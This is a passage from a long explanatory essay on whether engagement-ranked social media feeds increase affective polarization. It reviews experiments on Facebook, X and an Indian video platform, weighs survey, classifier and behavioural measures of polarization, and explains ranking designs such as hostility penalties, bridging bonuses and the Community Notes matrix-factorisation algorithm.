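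However, divisive content is not always extreme. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an experiment on about two million Twitter users, run by the company's researchers and outside academics. They found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links. There is good evidence that engagement ranking raises hostility on Twitter and X, and suggestive evidence that it does so on Facebook, but this doesn't show that every recommender leads people towards extremists.

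### Feelings about opponents have barely moved

If hostile posts had a lasting effect on people, removing engagement ranking should reduce affective polarization. Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but in surveys between two weeks and three months later, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization. They also removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds and detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

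In the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied echo chambers by showing some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Over three months, such posts made up 36% of what these people saw, compared with 54% in the control group. They also saw less uncivil language. None of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, changed detectably, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

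One objection to these experiments is that the echo-chamber experiment did not test engagement ranking. It demoted like-minded sources but did not stop comments and shares from raising a post's ranking. Politics was also a small part of the feed, with political posts making up only 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw. Meta's involvement, which was part of why critics distrusted the experiments, is a weaker objection because the company could not block publication, the academics received no payment, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan.

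Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, avoided both problems by working without the platform and using the feeds that X already offered. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

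Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

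Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry helps explain why the chronological feed had no political effect in the Meta experiment. In their study, people who newly received the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists and kept following them. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't give people the feed they would have had without it. Another possible explanation, which the researchers cannot rule out, is that people who choose a chronological feed have different personalities and respond differently to the same posts.

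This account explains why removing an algorithm may leave opinions unchanged, but not the result for affective polarization, which did not change when the algorithm was switched on either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. But they also cite an experiment that changed those feelings by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed, so rigidity can't be the whole explanation. The ordinary algorithm changes many things at once, and may not change the amount of hostility in the feed enough for a survey to detect the effect.

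The conservative shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the parties moved further apart on the issues without disliking each other more. The sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably, but a platform that tracked only affective polarization would have missed the shift.

### Leaving Facebook had opposite effects in two countries

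Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these experiments, run in France, and compares it with three others.

| Place and year | When people left Facebook | Effect of leaving on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | For a month, during the midterm elections | Less polarized between parties |
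| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | The week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide | More polarized towards other ethnic groups |
| United States, 2020 | During the presidential election | No significant effect |
| France, 2022 | During the presidential election | No overall effect, political or social |

The researchers in Bosnia and Herzegovina had not expected their result. They suspect that people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other ethnic groups express remorse, while those who left talked mostly with their own group, sharing memories of what other groups had done in the war. Arceneaux and colleagues also suggest that people may post more provocatively about party politics than about ethnicity, or that the two countries may differ too much to compare.

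The study in France measured both political and social polarization, partly to test whether the choice of measure explained the contradiction. Neither changed, so the question remains open. Many participants assigned to deactivate may not have left completely. Midway through, just over a third of them said they had not checked their feed at all, although the survey company was monitoring their accounts and some may have misunderstood the question.

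None of these experiments isolates the effect of ranking. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the hostile posts, but also loses contact with friends there, local groups and news, and the effect of leaving depends on what they do instead. The contrast between the United States and Bosnia and Herzegovina is more useful as a warning that a design that lowers hostility in one conflict may not lower it in another. This is partly why Stray wanted platforms to keep measuring.

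### What if ranking changes what people write?

Experiments on individual users can miss harm that reaches everyone. Suppose politicians have learned from engagement ranking to insult their opponents. People with a chronological feed see those insults too, and people who have left the platform hear them on the news or from relatives. An experiment measures the difference between its two groups, so harm that both suffer equally cancels out. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech from Facebook reached fighters at the front who had no internet access, because other people passed it on.

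A large experiment in India shows why creators don't react to such tests. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. The platform replaced the ranked feed with random posts for two million users and kept six million others as controls. The users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which in this study meant political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. But these users made up only 1% of the audience, so if a creator's toxic posts lost 27% of their views among them, the creator's total views would fall by about 0.3%. That is too little for creators to notice, so it wouldn't lead them to post less toxic videos. Kalra counts this as a strength, because stable incentives for creators make it easier to see what users want.

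Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers should study ranking as a selection process, in which the algorithm promotes some messages and users gradually learn what kind of post will spread. On this view, ranking could do serious long-term harm even if studies find only weak short-term persuasion. Milli and colleagues similarly point out that if Twitter's users have already learned to write what the algorithm promotes, the chronological feed is full of that writing too, so their comparison between feeds understates the algorithm's effect.

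The evidence that creators respond to ranking comes mostly from creators and politicians. Besides Peretti's email, European politicians complained about Facebook's ranking, and some called it a "hate algorithm". Ben Sasse, then a US senator, wrote in 2018 that several celebrities had told him they felt trapped. They had tried to stop provoking outrage, but went back to it when their audience figures collapsed. These people had unusually good information about what spread. But they also had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own conduct, and we can't infer from their accounts how much milder they would have been without it. American news headlines have become angrier and more fearful over about two decades, a period that began before Facebook existed, so other pressures probably contribute too.

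Kalra's results support a different objection, that audiences want hostile content and creators would supply it under any ranking. Users with random feeds saw fewer toxic posts, but were 18% more likely to share the ones they did see. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content used the platform less and reported spending more time on others. Survey answers about politics did not differ between the two groups, and Kalra could rule out differences of five percentage points or more. In a model fitted to the data, a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduced sharing of them by only 0.16%.

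Demand clearly matters, but so does ranking. Even in this experiment, people shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total. Kalra's model treats users' tastes as fixed. That may be reasonable over a month, but users may have acquired those tastes during years of ranked feeds. She also doesn't claim to have measured how creators would behave if a platform changed everybody's feed.

The argument about creators is plausible, and Facebook's internal findings on reshares fit it. The argument shows that short experiments could miss a serious harm, but their null results are not evidence that the harm exists. A proper test would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community, so that creators there noticed, and compare what people wrote and how they felt with the same measures in similar places where the ranking had not changed.

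### How much of the premise stands

Engagement ranking, as Twitter and Facebook have practised it, probably shows people more hostility than a simpler feed would. That is enough to justify changing what the formula rewards, since many users dislike the result and the readers in Milli's audit felt worse about their political opponents immediately afterwards. It has not been shown that the ranking makes people lastingly more hostile. Any effect on an average user's affective polarization over a few weeks or months is probably small, and the effect on whole societies over several years is unknown.

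Facebook apparently cut angry reactions by more than half, and lost only 0.18% of visits, by ignoring predicted comments and shares on political posts. Removing personalised ranking altogether reduced time spent on the Indian platform by 35%. The platforms and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a company can drop the signals most closely tied to hostility and keep most of its engagement. This weakens the case for a polarization objective in one respect, because the objective would have to achieve more than such a change does to be worth the risk of optimising another proxy.

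Ranking clearly affects how hostile the posts in a feed are, so a system could learn to reduce that hostility. It would have much less to learn from if it were rewarded for improving survey answers about the other party, because seven weeks of a completely different feed on X did not detectably change those answers.

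## How can polarization be measured?

A platform can measure polarization by asking users how they feel about their political opponents, rating the posts they see, or recording how they treat each other. Surveys come closest to measuring affective polarization, but they are slow and reach few people. Post ratings and behavioural records cover nearly everyone within seconds, but they may have little to do with how people regard each other. For example, a new ranking formula changes the posts in a feed immediately, while people's feelings about their opponents barely change in weeks.

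### Surveys come closest to the feeling itself

The standard survey measure is the feeling thermometer gap, the rating a person gives her own party minus the rating she gives the other:

$$G = T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{out}}$$

A hypothetical respondent who rates her own party at 75 degrees and the other at 20 has a gap of 55. The gap falls to 45 if she warms to the other party by ten degrees, or if her view of that party stays the same and she cools towards her own by ten. In the field experiment that Stray and colleagues ran on Facebook, Reddit and X, the gap shrank partly because participants warmed to the other party and partly because they cooled towards their own. A respondent can also have a small gap and still be hostile to the other party. Someone disillusioned with politics who rates her own party at 30 and the other at 10 has a gap of only 20, although she is colder towards the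 other party than the first respondent.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by subtracting the out-party rating from 100 and leaving out the in-party rating. The first respondent scores 80 on this measure of "partisan animosity", whatever she thinks of her own party. The study's American participants scored about 75 on average, which means they gave the other party about 25 degrees. A platform that has asked both questions can report the two ratings separately without losing any information.

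The thermometer takes only a minute to answer, and there are decades of American readings to compare it with. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. But passing moods also affect the readings. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, people who had just read 60 political posts ranked by engagement, typically for about seven minutes, scored eight points higher on animosity than people who had read no feed. Some of that difference would presumably have worn off by the next morning. Readings are comparable only if people answer at similar moments.

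Someone's dislike of a party doesn't show how they would act on it. Questions about social distance get a little closer to behavior by asking how comfortable a person is having close friends who support the other side. Stray and colleagues combined this question with the thermometer in a single index. The friendship question is still hypothetical, since someone may be comfortable with the idea of a Republican friend and not have one.

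Other questions ask about the feared harm directly. For support for partisan violence, respondents say how far violence by their own party would be justified if the other party won more races at the next election. For support for undemocratic practices, Jia and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, with four statements about their own party:

- It should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that support the other party.
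- Its governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed.
- Its governors should prosecute journalists who accuse its politicians of misconduct without revealing their sources.
- It should not accept the results of elections it loses.

The average answer was 15.6. Most people were already near the bottom of the scale, so scores had little room to improve. A small minority at the top may matter most for violence, but any ordinary sample will contain few of them, and some of those may be people who clicked carelessly.

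These questions are slow and expensive to ask repeatedly. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey but only 3,739 to their third, a few months later. Each respondent has also seen thousands of posts, and a survey answer doesn't show which ones influenced it. A ranking formula needs a number for each post, so engineers use measures of content.

### Toxicity is easy to score but is a different thing

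For most of the past decade, the usual tool for scoring hostile text was the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably make someone leave a discussion. Users sent in text and got back a score between 0 and 1. The service was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical history by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026).

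Perspective's accuracy was less impressive in a test cited by Hartmann and colleagues, which used tweets by members of Congress. Its F1 score against human judgements of political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold the researchers chose. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A classifier that found a third of the uncivil tweets, and was correct in a third of its flags, would score 0.33.

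Many of Perspective's errors arose because it scored each text in isolation, without information about who was speaking to whom. It mislabelled replies that opposed hate speech, and missed hatred that a reader could recognise only with background knowledge. Its scores also fit polarization poorly, because rudeness differs from hostility to a group. Two friends swearing at each other about football are rude, but a courteous essay arguing that supporters of the other party have no place in the country is much closer to destructive conflict.

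Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, although their text had not changed. A platform that relied on the service to monitor its feeds could have reported a similar improvement even if its content had stayed the same.

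According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw has accepted no new users since February and will not help existing users move to another service. Anyone with a long series of Perspective scores will have to continue it with another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can compare a replacement with the original.

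### Bridging attributes are closer, but people disagree about them

Jigsaw had also added experimental classifiers for qualities closer to the distinction between constructive and destructive conflict. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of comments labelled for six of these qualities. Four are desirable: reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion. The other two are alienation (treating opponents as inferior, less human or outside normal society) and moral outrage (anger at people who violate ethical standards).

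Alienation is close to what conflict researchers worry about, but moral outrage is a more doubtful choice. One of the dataset's examples is "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity", which isn't hostile to any political group. A measure that treats outrage as harmful will also treat anger at a real injustice as harmful.

These qualities are hard for people to recognise consistently. Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

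$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a pilot study with 40 crowdworkers, alpha for the candidate attributes was between 0.09 and 0.25. After the researchers refined the definitions and tried again, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.43.

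Schmer-Galunder and colleagues then hired a small group of American raters, discussed the definitions with them and held weekly meetings about difficult comments. They report better agreement between raters than traditional methods produce. This is good evidence that careful people can learn to apply the definitions in the same way, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary reader sees in a post, which is presumably what the post's effect on that reader depends on. The sample is also biased. The comments came from news sites between 2015 and 2017, and because the six qualities are rare, the researchers first used an existing model to select comments likely to show them. Any kind of curiosity or contempt that this model could not detect will be scarce in the dataset.

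### An eight-part scale built from survey questions

Jia and colleagues adapted survey measures to posts more directly. They started from eight attitudes that the sociologist Jan Voelkel and his colleagues had measured in people. Three concern the other party's supporters: animosity towards them, reluctance to have them as friends, and support for violence against them. Two concern democracy: support for undemocratic practices, and willingness to vote for candidates of one's own party who endorse such practices. The other three are opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. Each post is rated from 1 to 3 on how far it would promote each attitude in its audience, so its total lies between 8 and 24. Piccardi and colleagues later used the same eight attitudes to rerank feeds on X.

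Two members of Jia's team rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed very well (alpha of 0.895), though they had also written the coding scheme. The team then gave the scheme to the language model GPT-4. On 200 held-out test posts, the model's total scores agreed with the human totals at an alpha of 0.78, with a rank correlation of 0.75. This is much better agreement than Perspective achieved on incivility, and a platform can run such a model on every political post.

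Agreement varied widely between the parts of the total score, which the overall figure does not show. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity and 0.73 for support for violence, but 0.51 for biased evaluation of facts, 0.32 for undemocratic candidates and about zero for undemocratic practices. Posts supporting undemocratic candidates or practices were very rare, and the human raters gave 99% of the test posts the lowest score, 1, on both. GPT-4 matched the raters on 97.5% of posts for undemocratic candidates, while a program that always answered 1 would have matched them on 99%.

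The instructions to the model may have made matters worse. On the scale for support for undemocratic practices, a post that showed no such support still got a 2 if it contained name-calling, emotion or exaggeration. To get a 3, it had to support an undemocratic practice and contain name-calling plus either emotion or exaggeration. An insult unrelated to democracy therefore raised the score, while a calm proposal to ignore an election result didn't meet the conditions for any of the three ratings. The same features also determined the score for partisan animosity, so a single insult counted at least twice in the total. In practice, the scale is a good measure of heated partisan hostility but a poor measure of threats to democracy.

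Even a perfect classifier would measure only what people choose to post. Sarkar and Hadfield (2024) model this choice mathematically in *Rational Silence and False Polarization*. Users decide whether to speak and how harshly. Harsh language from their own side makes speaking more rewarding, and harsh language from the other side makes it less so. People with extreme views end up speaking intensely while moderates stay silent, so posts look more polarized although nobody's opinion has changed. The model is theoretical, but it describes how a content measure could diverge from a survey. A platform that got moderates to post again would improve its content score without changing anyone's opinion. That might still be worth doing, since people judge their opponents partly by what they read.

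### Behaviour is cheap to record and hard to interpret

A platform already logs who likes what, so it can look for posts that people on opposing sides approve of. One simple measure takes the lower of the two groups' approval rates:

$$B = \min(p_L, p_R)$$

Suppose 30% of left-leaning viewers and 2% of right-leaning viewers like one post, and 12% and 10% like another. The first post is more popular on average, but it scores 0.02 and the second scores 0.10, because the score is the lower of the two rates. The calculation takes very little computation, works in any language and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as respectful.

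Measuring approval across groups requires the platform to know or infer which side each user is on. A soup recipe could score as well as a post that helps opponents understand each other. If a feed dropped politics entirely, average approval across groups might rise while partisans continued to loathe each other. Some measures with similar names aren't based on users' behaviour. For the ranking that Stray and colleagues call "Diverse Approval", a language model predicted whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, so no actual Republicans or Democrats had to approve of it.

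Another behavioural measure is segregation, meaning how far people interact only with their own side. The E-I index, a common version, subtracts interactions within groups (*I*) from interactions between groups (*E*) and divides by the total:

$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The index runs from −1, when all contact is within parties, to +1, when all of it crosses party lines. With 300 replies across party lines and 700 within them, the index is −0.4. If partisans then sent 400 furious replies to their opponents, it would rise to 0 and the platform would look better integrated. Users of X often reply to posts that clash with their values, so this is a real danger for any index that counts replies as contact.

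Group size also affects the index. If 90% of users belong to the majority and everyone interacts at random, 82% of interactions will be within groups, so the index will be −0.64 even without segregation. A fair measure has to compare the observed index with that baseline.

More fundamentally, segregation may have little to do with hostility. The Meta experiment that cut like-minded posts in Facebook feeds by a third had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Segregation is a poor substitute for asking people how they feel about the other side, though it is still worth measuring for those who think citizens should hear opposing views.

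### Does less hostility mean less danger?

Affective polarization is the most popular target partly because many researchers think it leads to violence or democratic decline. The usual argument is that people who loathe the other party enough will keep voting for their own candidates even when those candidates break democratic rules, because losing seems worse. Stray and colleagues cite supporting work, including Orhan's (2022) comparison of democratic backsliding across countries and Kingzette and colleagues' (2021) article on how hostility undermines support for democratic norms.

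Other researchers doubt the connection. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) argue that affective polarization may not undermine democratic norms or accountability. Voelkel and colleagues (2023) reported that lowering partisan animosity did not reliably reduce antidemocratic attitudes.

Voelkel's team then tested 25 interventions on 32,059 people. As Jia and colleagues summarise the results, almost all the interventions reduced partisan animosity, but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence. If partisan animosity were the main cause of those attitudes, reducing it should have reduced them more often.

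The tests of feeds support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the first experiment by Jia and colleagues, a feed that ranked antidemocratic posts lower reduced animosity but had no detectable effect on support for undemocratic practices. With only about 200 people per feed, however, the study would probably have missed an effect much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for partisan violence, but they could easily have missed a fall as small as the one they found in affective polarization, which was only 0.027 standard deviations.

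Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Countries with more hostility may have weaker democracies because hostile voters tolerate rule-breaking, or because leaders who attack institutions also stir up hostility. In the second case, a feed that made voters friendlier would do little to restrain those leaders. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, but they typically shift feelings by a few degrees for a short time. They can't measure what decades of mutual hostility do to a country, or what happens among the few people who might become violent.

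A platform that lowers the thermometer gap can therefore claim to have reduced hostility, provided that people have warmed to their opponents. Reducing hostility has some value in itself, but it doesn't show that violence has become less likely. A company that cares about violence or democratic norms has to ask about them separately, and its surveys will probably be too small to detect modest changes.

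### Most countries do not have two parties

The thermometer gap is simple in the United States because there is one obvious out-party. In countries with more parties, whoever uses the measure has to decide which ones count as out-parties. Even in the United States, the gap has no clear meaning for people who support neither side, and Jia and colleagues excluded them.

A hypothetical voter in a four-party country rates her own party at 80 degrees, its coalition partner at 60, a moderate rival at 50 and an extremist party at 5. The gap between her rating of her own party and the plain average of her ratings of the other three is about 42. If that average is weighted by votes, and the extremist party has a fifth of the other three parties' combined vote while the partner and the rival split the rest equally, the gap is 35. If the measure uses only the party she likes least, the gap is 75. If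 the extremist party then loses all its voters, half to the partner and half to the rival, her weighted gap falls to 25, although her feelings have not changed.

Parties may also be the wrong groups to ask about. When researchers paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook, they measured feelings towards other ethnic groups, because ethnicity was the division that mattered there. In Kalra's experiment in India, the toxic posts attacked Muslims, and a question about political parties could have missed the hostility they spread. But people may be afraid to answer questions about ethnicity or religion honestly, and a company that records its users' ethnicity or religion creates a list that a hostile government might want.

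Content measures are also hard to transfer between countries. A classifier needs examples in the local language and raters who can recognise local insults. The bridging dataset reflects the judgments of a handful of American raters, and the scale used by Jia and colleagues refers specifically to Democrats and Republicans. Approval across groups is easier to transfer because software can infer the groups from patterns of likes, but someone who knows the country still has to check that those groups are the ones in conflict.

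The table sets out the main measures, with their speed and cost as a platform would experience them.

| Measure | What it captures | Speed and cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer gap | Warmth towards own side minus warmth towards the other | Weeks; costly to repeat | Which of the two ratings moved |
| Social distance | Comfort with close friends from the other side | Weeks; costly to repeat | Whether people have such friends |
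| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to justify violence | Weeks; needs very large samples | The few people who might act |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to break democratic rules for the party | Weeks; needs large samples | Small changes, since most answers are already low |
| Toxicity classifier | Rude or disrespectful language | Under a second; very cheap | Polite hostility, context and who is speaking |
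| Bridging attributes | Signs of constructive or destructive talk | Under a second; cheap once trained | Whether anger is justified |
| Eight-part antidemocratic scale | Mostly heated partisan hostility in posts | Seconds; some cost per post | Calm support for undemocratic acts |
| Approval across groups | Posts that opposing sides both like | Seconds; almost free | Whether the post has anything to do with the conflict |
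| Segregation of interactions | How often people engage across the divide | Seconds; almost free | Whether the contact is friendly |

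## How can a polarization measure be built into ranking?

A content classifier can score a post before anyone sees it. Survey answers and approval across groups are available only after people have read a post, so the ranking software has to predict them, as it already predicts likes and replies.

### Subtracting a hostility score

The simplest method takes a classifier's hostility score away from predicted engagement. Suppose a feed ranks posts by

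$$\text{score} = P(\text{like}) + 5\,P(\text{reply}) - \lambda H$$

where *H* is the hostility score, from 0 to 1, and λ is its weight. Three invented posts compete for the top of the feed. Post A announces a library's new opening hours, and post B mocks people who vote for the other party. Post C is a tenant's justified complaint that the council has ignored the damp in her flat. It is angry, and the classifier mistakes the anger for hostility.

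| Post | Like | Reply | Hostility score | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, library hours | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| B, partisan jibe | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| C, tenant's complaint | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Without the penalty, the order is C, B, A. With λ at 0.3, it is A, C, B. The jibe (B) drops to last place, as the platform intended, but the complaint (C) also loses first place to a notice about opening hours (A). If the classifier had correctly given the complaint 0.1, the complaint would have scored 0.34 and stayed well ahead.

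A smaller penalty would have worked better. Post A overtakes the jibe when λ passes about 0.21 and the complaint when λ passes about 0.28, so any value in between puts the jibe last and keeps the complaint first. In a real feed, an engineer could not choose λ this way, because she would not know which posts the classifier had misjudged, and thousands of candidate posts would each have different thresholds.

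The weight λ sets how much engagement is needed to offset a given amount of hostility. At λ = 0.3, an extra 0.1 of hostility lowers a post's score by 0.03, which could be offset by a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance of a like or 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a reply. The penalty also depends on the classifier's scale, so the same λ would penalise posts less after a retraining like the one that halved the number of prompts Perspective rated toxic.

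A penalty also pushes bad posts down without identifying good ones. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) argues that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good", because designers have to specify some objective. Here the formula still rewards engagement. If a cat video and a fair-minded explanation of the other party's tax plan both have a hostility score of zero, the one with more predicted likes and replies ranks higher.

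### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking, which Aviv Ovadya sketched in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), gives the algorithm a positive goal. A platform would infer the main divisions in a society and reward content that reduces them. It would favour, for example, an article about immigration that helped opposing sides understand each other over one that didn't. Ovadya considered chronological feeds a poor remedy because they reward whoever posts most. He also pointed out that a platform could use patterns of interaction and sharing instead of analysing what posts say, which helps with video and audio.

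In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn describe a platform that first builds a "relation model", a map of who tends to agree with whom. The map may be a network, or a space in which people who react alike are placed close together. The software uses the map to predict a signal for each post, then adds the weighted signal to the ranking formula. The signal they discuss most is approval from people who would normally disagree with the post's author.

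Friendly conversation across the divide would be a more ambitious signal. Ovadya and Thorburn imagine a platform that asks people to label exchanges as positive or not, trains a model on the labels, and promotes posts likely to start positive exchanges between users who are far apart on the map. Documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook describe similar experiments. It is unclear how many posts on a typical platform win approval across a divide. If few do, a feed could promote all of them and still look much the same.

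### The algorithm behind Community Notes

The best-documented bridging algorithm selects notes rather than posts. It is used in Community Notes, which Twitter launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes adding context to posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and software decides which notes everyone sees. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". That rule favours the side with more raters, because if nine raters in ten lean left, a note can pass with almost no support on the right.

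Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts every rating with the equation

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The term μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous user *u* is. The product of the user's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, raises the prediction when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the part of its helpfulness that neither generous raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

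The software starts from a table of who rated what, without labelling users as left or right. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings, and so assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike. This technique is called matrix factorisation. Recommenders normally use it to find items that match a user's tastes, but Community Notes sets the matching part aside and judges each note by its intercept.

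Suppose that 90 of 100 raters lean left, that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and that μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.4 for everyone.

| Note | Helpful to the left | Helpful to the right | Helpful overall | Slant | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 5% | 86% | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Q | 82% | 78% | 82% | −0.02 | 0.40 |

Under the old 84% rule, note P would have passed and note Q would have failed. The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe requires an intercept of at least 0.40, so Q appears under the post and P does not. The large left-leaning majority gives P no advantage because the slant accounts for P's support.

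Real notes seldom have enough ratings for such tidy sums. In the pilot the median note had four. If only left-leaning people have rated a note and all of them like it, the equation could attribute their approval to quality or to slant. To settle this, the software adds a charge for large numbers when it fits the equation, and minimises

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

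The software penalises an intercept five times as heavily as a slant of the same size, so it attributes approval to viewpoint as far as it can. In the example, suppose that only left-leaning raters have rated a note, and they rated it 0.6 above the baseline. The exact fit with the smallest penalty attributes 0.5 of this to slant and 0.1 to the intercept. For the intercept to reach 0.40, people on the other side have to rate the note highly too.

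The software then drops some raters and fits the equation again. The 2022 version kept raters only if at least 66% of their early ratings had matched the first run's verdicts. This rule and another for people who also wrote notes together removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. These rules keep out careless and malicious raters, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

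### Did the notes work?

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, showed some users potentially misleading tweets and showed others the same tweets with notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a tweet's claim. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by only 22%, no better than the average for all the notes tested. Both parties also found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

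The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to choose between several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. In a new survey in April 2022, notes reduced agreement by 26%, although that survey also used different notes. In a separate experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

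The measured effect depended on the survey question. If the researchers had asked only whether a tweet was accurate, they would have found no significant effect. They suspect that some people accept a correction but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. Relying on accuracy ratings, a seemingly reasonable proxy for belief, would have hidden most of the notes' effect.

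These results are good evidence that the algorithm finds notes people in both parties consider useful, but they don't show whether it reduces hostility, because nobody asked the participants how they felt about the other party.

Community Notes now sets a higher threshold for a note if more raters call it incorrect than expected, given their viewpoints and the note's slant. Another model holds a note back if it predicts that the note will later lose its "helpful" status. An unofficial copy of Community Notes announcements describes notes written by AI and a check that compares a note's score with the score from randomly sampled raters. X publishes the algorithm's code, so outsiders can run it. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a version of the system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that relies on users in place of outside fact-checkers.

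### From notes to posts

X has tried to extend the method to the feed. In June 2025 it was testing a way to spotlight posts that are popular among users who normally disagree, according to an Axios report cited by CJR (2025). A bridging term could enter the ranking formula as a bonus,

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_a w_a\,P(a \mid u,p) + \beta\, b(p)$$

where *b* is the post's intercept, or a prediction of it, and β is the weight on bridging.

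Posts are harder to rank this way than notes. Community Notes can keep a note hidden until enough people have rated it, and Wojcik and colleagues accepted missing some good notes in order to show few bad ones. A feed has to rank a post while it is still current, usually before many people on either side have reacted. In addition, raters judge whether a note is helpful, whereas a like on a post may mean that the reader agrees, is amused or knows the author.

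Bridging also requires some agreement between opposing groups. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that in an extreme case their algorithm might select good notes only on trivial topics, though in practice they saw good ones on contentious political and health questions. Bridging would correct the classifier's mistake about the tenant's complaint if people in both parties sympathise with her. But if supporters of the party that runs the council take offence, her post would get a low intercept, however justified it is.

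### Predicting what users would say in a survey

A platform can also ask people about posts directly. It shows a small random sample of users a question just after they have read a post, such as whether it made them feel better or worse about supporters of the other party. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from what the platform knows about the post and the reader. The model then predicts an answer for every candidate post, including for users who never see a survey, and the ranking formula gives that prediction a weight:

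$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_a w_a\,P(a \mid u,p) + w_s\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid u,p]$$

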